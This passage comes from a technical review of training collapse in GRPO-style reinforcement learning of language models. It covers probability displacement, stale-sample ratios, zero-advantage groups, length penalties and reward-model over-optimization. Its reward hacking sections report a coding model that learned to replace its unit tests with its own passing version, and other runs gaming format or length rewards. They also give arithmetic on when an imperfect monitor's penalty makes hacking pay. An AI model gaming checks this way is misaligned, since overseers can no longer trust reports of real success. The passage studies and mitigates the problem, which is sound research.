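They tested this by scaling up the positive advantages until they balanced the negative ones. They also tried other ratios on Qwen2.5-3B, without the rest of their method. When penalties dominated, the model's language deteriorated and training eventually collapsed. When rewards dominated, training was stable but reached a lower reward. The balance therefore affects stability, though the test doesn't show that displacement is the reason.

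Another of their experiments fits displacement better. Every block of reasoning begins with the same marker, so right and wrong answers push its probability in opposite directions. The researchers added the marker automatically, so the policy no longer had to generate or train on it. This change alone let Qwen2.5-7B complete all 205 steps, although about 7% of its outputs were still close to nonsense. Supplying the marker also prevents some formatting errors, which may account for part of the improvement.

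*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) attributes the collapse to a sharp fall in importance ratios. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) summarises several other proposed causes, including answers that degenerate into a fixed template regardless of the question. Some of these may be later stages of the same decline.

### Learning from old answers

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 updates on each batch of answers, where four is typical. To find out why loose clipping led to collapse, they studied runs that allowed importance ratios from 0 to 5 instead of the usual 0.8 to 1.2.

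Before the collapse, the average importance ratio of penalised tokens dropped sharply because training repeatedly penalised the policy for the same outdated wrong answers. The researchers looked for tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001, meaning they had become more than 10,000 times less likely than when the old policy sampled them. They then removed different tokens from the wrong answers that contained such a token.

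| Tokens removed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| Only the tokens with tiny ratios | Collapse |
| Tokens after the first tiny ratio, except others with tiny ratios | Stable |
| All tokens after the first tiny ratio | Stable |
| The whole answer | Stable |

This is a good causal test because the runs used the same model, rewards, optimizer and clipping range. Tiny ratios were an early sign of the collapse, but removing the tokens that had them didn't prevent it. Removing the ordinary tokens that came after them prevented the collapse, even with the tiny-ratio tokens left in.

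The second mask removes tokens with tiny ratios, which hardly affect the update, and this helps explain why it failed. With the wide clipping range, a penalised token's weight in the gradient is its advantage times its ratio. For an advantage of −0.58, a token with a tiny ratio has a weight of at most 0.00006 in magnitude, compared with 0.58 for a token whose ratio is 1.

The third mask's success is more informative, but the experiment lacks one control. In a longer run, this mask removed about 12% of all tokens during the first batch, all of them penalised. Removing the same number of penalised tokens at random would show whether their position matters or whether reducing the number of penalties is enough.

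Tian, Xie and Wei explain the result with the probability of reaching each token. For token t, the current policy's probability of writing all the preceding text, relative to the old policy's, is:

R = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₜ₋₁

Suppose token 50 has a ratio of 0.0001 and every other token has a ratio of 1. The current policy then reaches token 51 only once for every 10,000 times the old policy did. An exact correction would multiply token 51's weight by 0.0001, but GRPO uses only the token's own ratio and gives it full weight. The policy therefore keeps receiving large updates from text it would almost never write, and these updates also change its behaviour elsewhere. The researchers prove that this mismatch can become arbitrarily large even when the later tokens' own ratios are all 1. The proof doesn't show that the mismatch causes collapse, so the claim that it does depends on the masking experiment.

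The final method ignores a wrong answer once any of its tokens has a tiny ratio. With 1,024 updates per batch, it averaged 48.0% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 47.3% with four updates per batch, and 41.8% with 1,024 updates and standard clipping. The final method took 18.1 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for GRPO with four updates per batch. It matched or beat that version of GRPO on four of five models, but scored about two points lower on the base version of Qwen3-8B.

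Very large ratios can also do damage. When the researchers removed the upper clipping limit, accuracy fell to 43.6% even though the method still ignored the harmful answers. To deal with old answers, Miao and colleagues' gradient gating instead draws a new batch when the output layer's gradient surges.

### Variance after tool calls

Microsoft's blog post *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) attributes instability to the tokens that follow tool calls. According to the post, tools return unfamiliar text, and the tokens after it are often unlikely under the reference policy. Small policy changes can then produce very large probability ratios, so a few tokens dominate the gradient and increase its variance.

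The post's main measurement is the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio per token, calculated separately for text-only contexts and for text after tool calls. In a small experiment with one open-weight model, this value grew steadily after tool calls but stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts. Average loss, reward and entropy showed no warning signs. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which suggests that tool output contributed to it.

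The measurement doesn't show that the gradient became more variable. An absolute log-ratio of 3 means a token became either 20 times more likely or 20 times less likely. The squared ratio, which Microsoft uses to estimate variance, is about 400 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second. The post's formula also compares the current policy with the reference policy, whereas GRPO's importance ratio uses the policy that sampled the answer. A token can drift far from the reference policy while its importance ratio stays close to 1. The experiments were short, and the post reports no collapse in them.

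### One mechanism or several?

Displacement is probably a separate mechanism from the damage caused by old answers. Displacement occurs with fresh answers and affects text that right and wrong answers share, while the damage from old answers comes from text that the current policy now rarely produces. When Tian, Xie and Wei used each batch for only four updates, their method did not ignore any answers. Deng, Li and colleagues used each batch for about two updates, so the same method would probably do little for their search agents.

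Microsoft's account also differs from the displacement account. Deng, Li and colleagues found that the first turn, before any search results, lost probability fastest, while Microsoft found growing ratios only after tool calls. Both findings could be true, because Deng's team measured average probabilities and Microsoft measured extreme ratios. Measuring both in the same collapsing run would show which change comes first.

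None of these studies varied the optimizer. Deng, Li and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth throughout, and Tian, Xie and Wei used AdamW at the same rate. Microsoft claims, without showing a comparison, that changes to the optimizer can delay the failure but don't reliably prevent it. The experiments show that changing the loss can prevent collapse at these settings, but a different optimizer or smaller steps might also prevent it.

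Researchers could use the single-update test to find out, with little compute, whether displacement depends on the optimizer. They would start from the same weights and answers, apply one update with each of AdamW, SGD and Muon at equal update RMS, and compare how much probability the correct answers lose.

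## Groups of answers that all score the same

When all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero, so the group gives no reward gradient. *ExTra* (2026) proves that GRPO's clipped objective is then zero whatever the weights are, so even extreme importance ratios contribute nothing. These groups explain well why a run stops improving or can't recover, but they are a much weaker explanation for a fall in reward.

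### How often it happens

Suppose that a policy solves a question with probability p and that its G answers are independent. With right-or-wrong scoring, the chance of a zero-advantage group is the chance that all answers are right plus the chance that all are wrong:

P(zero advantage) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of solving the question | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
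| 0.9 | 82% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The formula is symmetric, so a question the policy solves 1% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 99% of the time. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write faster code for graphics processors, works through the case of a 6% success rate. At that rate, 61% of groups of eight answers have no gradient.

Applying the formula to a policy's average accuracy greatly underestimates the share of unanimous groups, because problems differ in difficulty. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 3,000 problems. The model solved 56.8% of the problems on all eight attempts and 17.4% on none, so 74% of the groups were unanimous. Its average accuracy must have been between 60% and 79%. If all the problems had been equally hard, at most 16% of the groups would have been unanimous at that accuracy.

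GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the signal disappears abruptly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a formula by which the only correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of √(7/1) = 2.65, and a single wrong answer among seven correct ones gets −2.65. The squared advantages add up to 8 in every mixed group, so a group keeps its full influence until all eight answers score the same and every advantage becomes zero.

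A model can still be learning when a high share of its groups have zero advantage. Verma nearly stopped a run with a 32-billion-parameter model because about 70% of its steps had a reward and a loss of exactly zero. The average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning. In another of his runs, the reward stayed at zero for all 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model.

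### The theorem behind the idea

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result before GRPO existed. Let V(x) be the expected reward for prompt x, and σ(x) the standard deviation of the reward over all the answers that the policy might give. Then:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ σ(x)^(2/3)

L is the length of the answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the weights can affect the logits. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. This holds even when the expected reward is very low, because the limit depends only on the spread of the rewards. Earlier work covered the special case of a policy that nearly always gives the same output.

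PPO has the same weakness. AdamW doesn't fix it because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with a small spread in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Razin and colleagues found many prompts with low reward and almost no spread in three of the seven datasets they examined. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding entropy weren't enough to fix this. A short round of supervised fine-tuning worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on only 1% of the prompts let the later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

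The theorem concerns the average over all possible answers, but GRPO samples only a few. If the policy solves a question 1% of the time, the true gradient isn't zero, but 92% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer and so give a gradient estimate of zero.

### Virtual scores

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of zero-advantage groups with the Advantage Collapse Rate, the fraction of groups in a batch whose scores have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically one millionth. In GRPO runs with six Qwen2.5 models on 500 mathematics problems, the average rate was between 28% and 45%.

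Across 245 training set-ups, the rate over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. This makes the rate useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence of cause because the set-ups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. A weak model will have both more all-wrong groups and lower final accuracy, whether or not those groups impair its training.

One remedy adds virtual scores to a group whose answers all score the same, before the software computes the mean and standard deviation. With eight correct answers and one virtual score of 0.5, the mean falls to 0.944 and each real answer gets an advantage of +0.35. If all eight answers are wrong, adding one virtual score of 0.1 gives each real answer an advantage of −0.35.

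Equal advantages can't show which of the eight answers was best, but they aren't empty either. Averaged over many samples, they point towards a higher chance of solving the question:

E[∇log π(y) | y correct] = ∇p / p

−E[∇log π(y) | y wrong] = ∇p / (1 − p)

When p is already close to 1, it can hardly rise, so ∇p is small and the update is mostly noise. This fits the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where filling only the all-wrong groups raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 63.2%, and filling only the all-correct groups raised it to 60.8%. Filling both gave 67.2%. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) also warns against simply adding more zeros to all-correct groups. By its formulas, adding eight zeros instead of one raises each correct answer's advantage from 0.33 to 0.97, but it finds that this does not improve performance.

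In He and colleagues' experiments, all six models scored lower on GSM8K after GRPO training than before it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 80.2% to 49.8%, while its MATH score rose from 31.8% to 58.6%. With virtual scores, five of the six still finished below their starting level. Groups that produce no gradient cannot cause a 30-point drop, so either training on the other groups lowered accuracy or the test conditions favoured the untrained models.

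### A reading agent stuck at −2

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) reports the clearest example of lock-in. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered HotpotQA questions by choosing documents to read over at most three turns. A valid answer earned its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. An answer that broke the required format earned −2. The table shows GRPO's results on 1,000 test questions.

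| Step | F1 (format errors count as 0) | Answers with format errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% |
| 150 | 0 | 100% |
| 200 | 0 | 100% |

At step 200, every rollout in the training log scored −2, so every group had zero advantage, and the policy loss was exactly zero. The model produced random tokens in several scripts and no longer read any documents. The identical scores are the evidence of a deadlock. The log's average advantage would be zero in any case, because GRPO's advantages always sum to zero within a group, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also points out.

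The timing of the collapse contradicts Dou's claim that the lock-in was its root cause. The lock-in explains why the model never recovered, but something else must have caused the collapse. Most of the fall took place between steps 50 and 100, and each group contained two answers. If training answers broke the format as often as test answers did, then a third of the pairs at step 50 contained one valid and one invalid answer (2 × 0.211 × 0.789 = 0.33), and 17% still did at step 100. In every such pair the valid answer had the higher score, so the reward gradient was still pushing the model towards the correct format while the model was using it less and less often.

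One possible cause of the collapse is the group size of two. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives both answers an advantage of size 1 whenever their scores differ at all, so a pair with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.51 pushes the policy as hard as a pair scoring 1 and −2. Another possible cause is the entropy bonus in the loss, weighted at 0.01, which favours randomness regardless of the reward. The logged entropy was about 4,809. With a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, entropy can't exceed about 12 per token, so this figure must be a sum over hundreds of tokens. If the same sum entered the loss, the bonus was about 48 and would have far outweighed the reward. Repeating the run from step 50 without the bonus, and again with larger groups, would test both explanations.

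Dou's method also rewards each document by how much it raises a frozen model's log-probability of the correct answer. With these extra rewards, F1 reached 0.518 by step 200, with format errors at 12.3%. Dou attributes this result to the variation that the rewards add to each group, but the policy can also learn from them which documents are useful. Random extra rewards would be a good control because they would add variation without that information. Each method had only one run, and earlier runs of both methods with a 1.5-billion-parameter model were unstable.

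### Rewards for short answers

Adding a length term to the reward breaks ties between equally correct answers, so it should reduce the number of zero-advantage groups. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, many runs with this term collapsed. The runs trained Qwen3-1.7B using LoRA and AdamW, with a learning rate of 5e-6 and groups of 16. The table shows MATH-500 results after 1,200 steps, except for the accuracy-only run, whose results are from step 1,000.

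| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Accuracy only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers, first seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers, second seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| The same bonus, with a length term of 0.01 for wrong answers | 65.8% | 901 |
| GRPO-LEAD: a brevity bonus, and −1 for every wrong answer | 55.8% | 1,005 |
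| ACOER, the study's own adaptive bonus | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The second seed weakens the conclusion that the length term for wrong answers made the difference, because that run collapsed without one. The study reports collapses in all eight runs with a continuous length signal on wrong answers and in only one of the six others. The second seed accounts for that one, so GRPO-LEAD, which also collapsed, must be among the eight, even though its printed formula gives all wrong answers the same score.

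The proposed mechanism has two further problems. Tiny length differences in all-wrong groups cannot produce advantages that grow without limit, contrary to the study's claim. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.9, and the study's own equation gives exactly 1 for a group of two. The printed penalty for a wrong answer is −β(1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the answer's length and L the maximum. It penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, so it should make answers longer, though the code may differ from the formula.

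Dividing by the standard deviation explains why a very small length term can matter. In a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, only length separates the scores, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.10. The same is true of the bonus for correct answers. For a model with 88.8% accuracy, all-correct groups are probably much more common than all-wrong ones, and in each of them the policy learns only to be brief. This would also explain the two collapses that occurred without a length signal on wrong answers. Once the policy has stopped writing long answers, its groups contain no successful long answer to reinforce, which may be why accuracy didn't recover.

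ACOER measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers, and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. Rewards with a simple length threshold were also stable. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* found that the share of groups whose answers all got the same reward passed one half about 200 steps before accuracy fell, which gave an early warning of collapse. Continuous length terms should make exact ties rare, so this is another reason to doubt that the code matched the printed rewards.

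Other experiments suggest that the strength and target of the penalty matter more than whether scores differ. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a penalty weight of 1.0 shortened answers but limited performance gains, while a weight of 0.33 preserved most of them. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalising the length of whole answers led to lower accuracy than penalising individual steps according to how much progress they made. *The Halt Vector* compared a single token limit for all problems with a separate limit for each. On stored answers, the single limit left about 52% of problems without a signal, compared with about 1% for the separate limits, but the single limit did better in training.

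Length can also collapse without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, apparently because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning.

### A summariser that filled its limit with numbers

In an informal experiment, the blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was:

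r = −|20 − number of characters|

The model could write up to 256 tokens. Before it had seen 1% of the data, it began answering every prompt with random numbers until it reached that limit. All eight answers then had the same length, so their scores were equal and learning stopped.

The post's author calls this reward hacking, but the final score was poor:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Any 20 characters, including nonsense | 0 |
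| Nothing at all | −20 |
| A 100-character summary | −80 |
| 256 digits | −236 |
| 256 tokens of English, about 1,000 characters | about −980 |

The policy could have hacked the reward by writing 20 characters of nonsense, but it ended up scoring 216 points below what it would have earned by writing nothing.

Whether the reward rose depends on the scores of the starting answers, which the post shows only in charts. Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so 256 tokens of digits contain only 256 characters. If the untrained model usually wrote until it reached the token limit, switching to digits raised its reward from about −980 to −236, and the reward stalled there. If its summaries averaged fewer than 256 characters, the reward fell, and the run is a reward collapse. In both cases, the policy failed to find a way to score highly without doing the task.

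### What moves the weights afterwards

When every group in a batch has zero advantage, the KL term can still change the policy. In the summarisation run its weight was only 0.001, but the KL divergence fell to about 0.05 after the lock-in while the reward stayed flat. The policy may have settled on nonsense to which the original model also assigned high probability, such as a long repetition. A low KL divergence per token therefore doesn't prove that the answers are normal again.

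The effect of the KL penalty also depends on where the software applies it. *ARES* (2025) explains that a KL term in the loss is not multiplied by the advantage, so it still affects training when all advantages are zero. Some software instead subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Answers with equal task scores then differ slightly in total reward, and GRPO's division turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. This would pull the policy towards the reference policy much harder than the small KL weight suggests.

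The penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) measures divergence from the policy that sampled the current batch. Removing it made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse, so the penalty can help prevent collapse. It can't rescue a run that is already stuck, because at the start of each batch the current policy is identical to the sampling policy and the penalty has no gradient.

AdamW's momentum also keeps the weights moving after the gradient becomes zero. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a weight whose gradient had long been constant moves about as far as it would in nine more ordinary steps. Weight decay is negligible here, since at a learning rate of 5e-6 and a decay of 0.01 it shrinks the weights by 0.005% in 1,000 steps.

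When the reward gradient vanishes and only a weak KL gradient remains, how far the model drifts can depend heavily on the optimizer. If the KL gradient is a tenth as large as the earlier reward gradient, SGD's steps stay at a tenth of their former length. AdamW's steps grow back to full length as its average of squared gradients adjusts, which takes about 4,600 steps with β₂ = 0.999 but only 90 with β₂ = 0.95. Muon always takes full-sized steps and needs about 50 of them to turn in the new direction.

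Zero-advantage groups could contribute to a fall in reward by making the remaining gradient noisier. If 92% of the groups in a batch of 128 questions are unanimous, only about ten questions supply the reward gradient, and its random error relative to the signal is about 3.5 times as large. AdamW and Muon then scale this gradient back up towards the normal step size. DAPO avoids the problem by sampling more questions until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. He and colleagues found that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH from 65.0% to 68.3% but required 1.8 times as much sampling, while only dropping the unanimous groups gave 67.1%. Ordinary GRPO did not collapse on MATH in that comparison, so the same test on a run that does collapse would show whether the extra noise contributes to collapse.

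## Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the measured reward usually rises while the quality of the answers collapses. The reward can still collapse if the developers correct the reward signal, so that answers that used to score well suddenly score badly. It can also collapse if the policy exaggerates the exploited behaviour until its text degenerates and no longer earns even the faulty reward.

The term also has looser uses, as with the summarisation run that ended in random digits and with objective-level hacking.

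### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long training on a flawed reward keeps improving a policy. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained a policy with PPO on a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

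The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed this curve:

R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero at the peak:

d = exp(a/b − 1)

For a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = e ≈ 2.72, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 7.4. The table lists values further along the same curve.

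| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

The peak is sensitive to b. At b = 0.4, it moves to a KL divergence of 20 and a gain of 1.79. Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, so a larger proxy helped by lowering b. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The gain returns to zero when d reaches e times its value at the peak. A policy whose answers are best at step 1,000 would therefore lose all of its gain by about step 2,700.

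Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline by themselves. Suppose that true quality and the proxy's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Answers that the proxy rates 2 points above average will then be 1 point above average in true quality, on average. Selecting for a high proxy score therefore still improves the answers, but only half as much as the scores suggest. For quality to decline, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being larger on the unusual answers that training favours.

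The gold score also declined under best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so the optimizer, learning rate and loss can't have caused that decline.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model. The logarithmic formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well. The evidence for a peak is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the logarithm.

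Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3, so moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of 13.3 cannot raise the limit.

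In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the best true gain grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, but ln M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Under either form, the gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted stored answers and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

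The basic pattern persists in recent training runs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most answers, and even to the models' reasoning, which it did not score. As a remedy, they had a language model periodically read recent rollouts and write penalties for such habits. Training could then continue for longer and gave better results.

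In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well only on its training examples, whereas an over-optimized one also scores higher on new prompts, but the measure was wrong from the start. Testing on new prompts with the same scorer therefore doesn't reveal hacking.

### A coding model that replaced its tests

Programs that check answers can have loopholes too. *Steering RL Training*, a blog post with open code, describes one that Qwen3-4B found without being told to look for it. A test function named in the prompt checked the model's solutions to programming problems. Because of a deliberate flaw, the model could replace the real tests by defining a function with the same name in its answer. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5. Training ran for 200 steps using GRPO with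 LoRA, 16 answers per problem and a learning rate of 7e-5.

Before training, the model tried to replace the tests with its own version in only 0.09% of answers. In every observed run, it learned the hack in about 80 to 100 steps. On test problems after training, 79% of answers passed only the model's own version of the tests, and another 14% were correct but still replaced the tests. The evaluation used different function names, so the model had not just memorised one name.

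At least 93% of these answers would have earned full marks, for an average reward of about 3.3. If the developers had then closed the loophole, the average would have fallen to about 1 in a single step, with no change in the weights or the optimizer. On a chart, this would look like a sudden reward collapse.

The model solved about 12% of the test problems before training and between 14% and 21% afterwards, so its real success rate did not collapse. The hack mostly replaced improvement that training should have produced, although in some runs correct answers were becoming rarer towards the end.

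Two sets of control runs suggest that the reward caused the hacking. The same training led to almost no hacking when the flaw was absent. Hacking also stayed near zero when the flaw was present but every hacked answer received a 3-point penalty, and the model became better at programming than in the runs without the flaw. Both comparisons used three seeds.

A less accurate monitor shows how directly the average reward determines the outcome. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hacked answer earns on average:

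0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

With a penalty of 3, hacking earns 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest but wrong answer, and it took over in one of three such runs. For a penalty P, hacking earns less than an honest failure when 3.5 − 0.9P is below 0.5, so P must exceed 3.33. If the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of the honest failures, P must exceed 3.75.

Leaving the hacked answers out of the gradient worked slightly less well, with 0.9% hacking. Correct answers that also replaced the tests still earned full reward, so this behavior continued to spread.

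### A reward for format alone

In an informal experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the reward depended only on whether the model put its final answer inside the required tags. Training used GRPO on 100 problems from GSM8K. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, judged by the last number in each answer, fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

A second run used a reward that weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and correct formatting from 0.390 to 0.838. The model and training settings were the same, so the reward probably caused the difference. However, each run had only one seed, and the two used different graphics processors.

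Zero advantages can't explain most of the fall in accuracy. They have been suggested as the cause because, once every answer has the right format, all advantages are zero and nothing keeps accuracy from falling. But accuracy had already dropped to 0.060 at step 20, when 3.2% of answers still broke the format and roughly a quarter of the groups of eight should still have had mixed scores.

A third run rewarded only correct answers inside the tags. Accuracy by that measure rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but most of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from formatting, which rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Accuracy judged by the last number in each response rose only from 0.265 to 0.282.

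### A reward for every step

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, compared three rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH problems. The outcome reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The process reward came from a model that rated the plausibility of each line of reasoning without access to the correct answer. The distillation reward scored each token based on the probability a stronger model assigned to it.

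All 54 runs used GRPO and AdamW for 100 steps, with 18 runs per reward. Accuracy started at 0.375.

| Reward | Accuracy | Peak standard deviation of the advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.52 at the end | 0.64 |
| Distillation | 0.43 at the end | 1.00 |
| Process | 0.48 at its peak, then 0 | 9.05 |

The process runs peaked between steps 20 and 40 and collapsed by steps 60 to 80, at every LoRA size and in full fine-tuning. The policy wrote more and more lines until it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens without giving a final answer. Under distillation, the responses also grew to the limit but still contained a final answer.

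The outcome runs were stable with the same optimizer and learning rates, so the process reward, or the way the software turned it into advantages, caused the collapse. It is less clear which one did. The software added up the scores of all remaining lines, which favoured answers with many plausible lines and made the advantages very large. Their spread peaked around step 28, when answers were still short. Gernitis concludes that advantages nine times the normal size acted like a learning rate nine times as high and drove the policy towards the hack.

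That is unlikely under AdamW, which adjusts its steps for the size of the gradients. If the gradients became nine times as large at step 28 and stayed that large, AdamW's steps would become at most about 1.4 times as long with the usual settings, because in such a short run the large gradients would soon dominate the running average. The larger advantages would also make the KL penalty about nine times weaker relative to the reward, which may have mattered more.

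Dividing the summed advantages by their overall spread would distinguish between the two explanations, because it would make the advantages smaller but keep the incentive to write more lines. If the policy still collapsed, the incentive would be the more likely cause.

### One loophole or many

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the opposite difficulty of getting models to hack at all. The project used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of loophole, each with its own flawed grader. It measured hacking as the gap between the flawed grader's score and a secure grader's score for the same answers. In an example run with Qwen3, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of the gap came from honest but incorrect attempts that the flawed graders accepted. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models learned hacking very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to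 look for loopholes.

The choice of model may explain some of this. After supervised fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar ones without being asked in about 25% of cases, compared with less than 5% for Qwen3 32B. When prompted to use exploits, both succeeded about 35% of the time. But Qwen3-4B, which belongs to the same family as EleutherAI's models, learned to replace its tests within 100 steps.

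The number of problems that share a loophole could be another reason. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication questions. For each question, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer but kept the total number of grading errors constant.

The model uses the same weights for every question, so a change on one question affects the others. Let V be the average score and u the share of questions on which the grader accepts a particular wrong answer. That answer has an advantage of 1 − V on those questions and −V on the rest. If the model gives it equally often everywhere and all questions influence each other equally, the average push is:

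u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

At an average score of 0.5, a wrong answer that works on three quarters of the questions gets a push of +0.25, while one that works on a single question gets −0.48. The average score rises as the model improves, so a hack can spread early in training and disappear later. The rising average does not suppress a hack that works on every question. When each question had its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing an error no longer mattered.

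Replacing the test function worked on every problem Qwen3-4B saw, while in EleutherAI's project each loophole presumably worked on only a small share of the problems. The difference in results fits the formula, but the two projects also differed in model size, problems and prompts. Nobody has tested the formula on a full-sized language model.

### Learning rate and KL penalty

Li and colleagues also varied the optimizer and the learning rate. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong was about 0.13 before training, and the table shows how much it changed.

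| Training method | Wrong answer accepted on 1 question | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −0.10 | +0.66 |
| Plain SGD | about −0.08 | about +0.87 |

The +0.03 change is within its margin of error, and results varied widely across the ten seeds. Tripling Adam's learning rate produced a large increase in every seed. At a learning rate of 0.01, even the wrong answer that earned reward on only one question spread, and true accuracy in that setting collapsed to 0.275. The hack that earned reward on every question took over completely under plain SGD, so it did not depend on Adam's scaling or momentum. The reward signal reinforced the hack, but the learning rate strongly affected whether it took over.

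In theory, a KL penalty should preserve whatever mixture of honest and hacked answers the model started with. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and r(y) is the reward for answer y. The probabilities of a correct answer and a hacked one with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. This protects a model that rarely hacks on problems it can solve. On a problem it cannot solve, the hack may be the only answer that earns any reward, and a weak penalty will not keep it rare. The penalty can also reduce accuracy. In the tiny model, training normally suppressed the error that worked on one question, but a penalty of 0.3 prevented this and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

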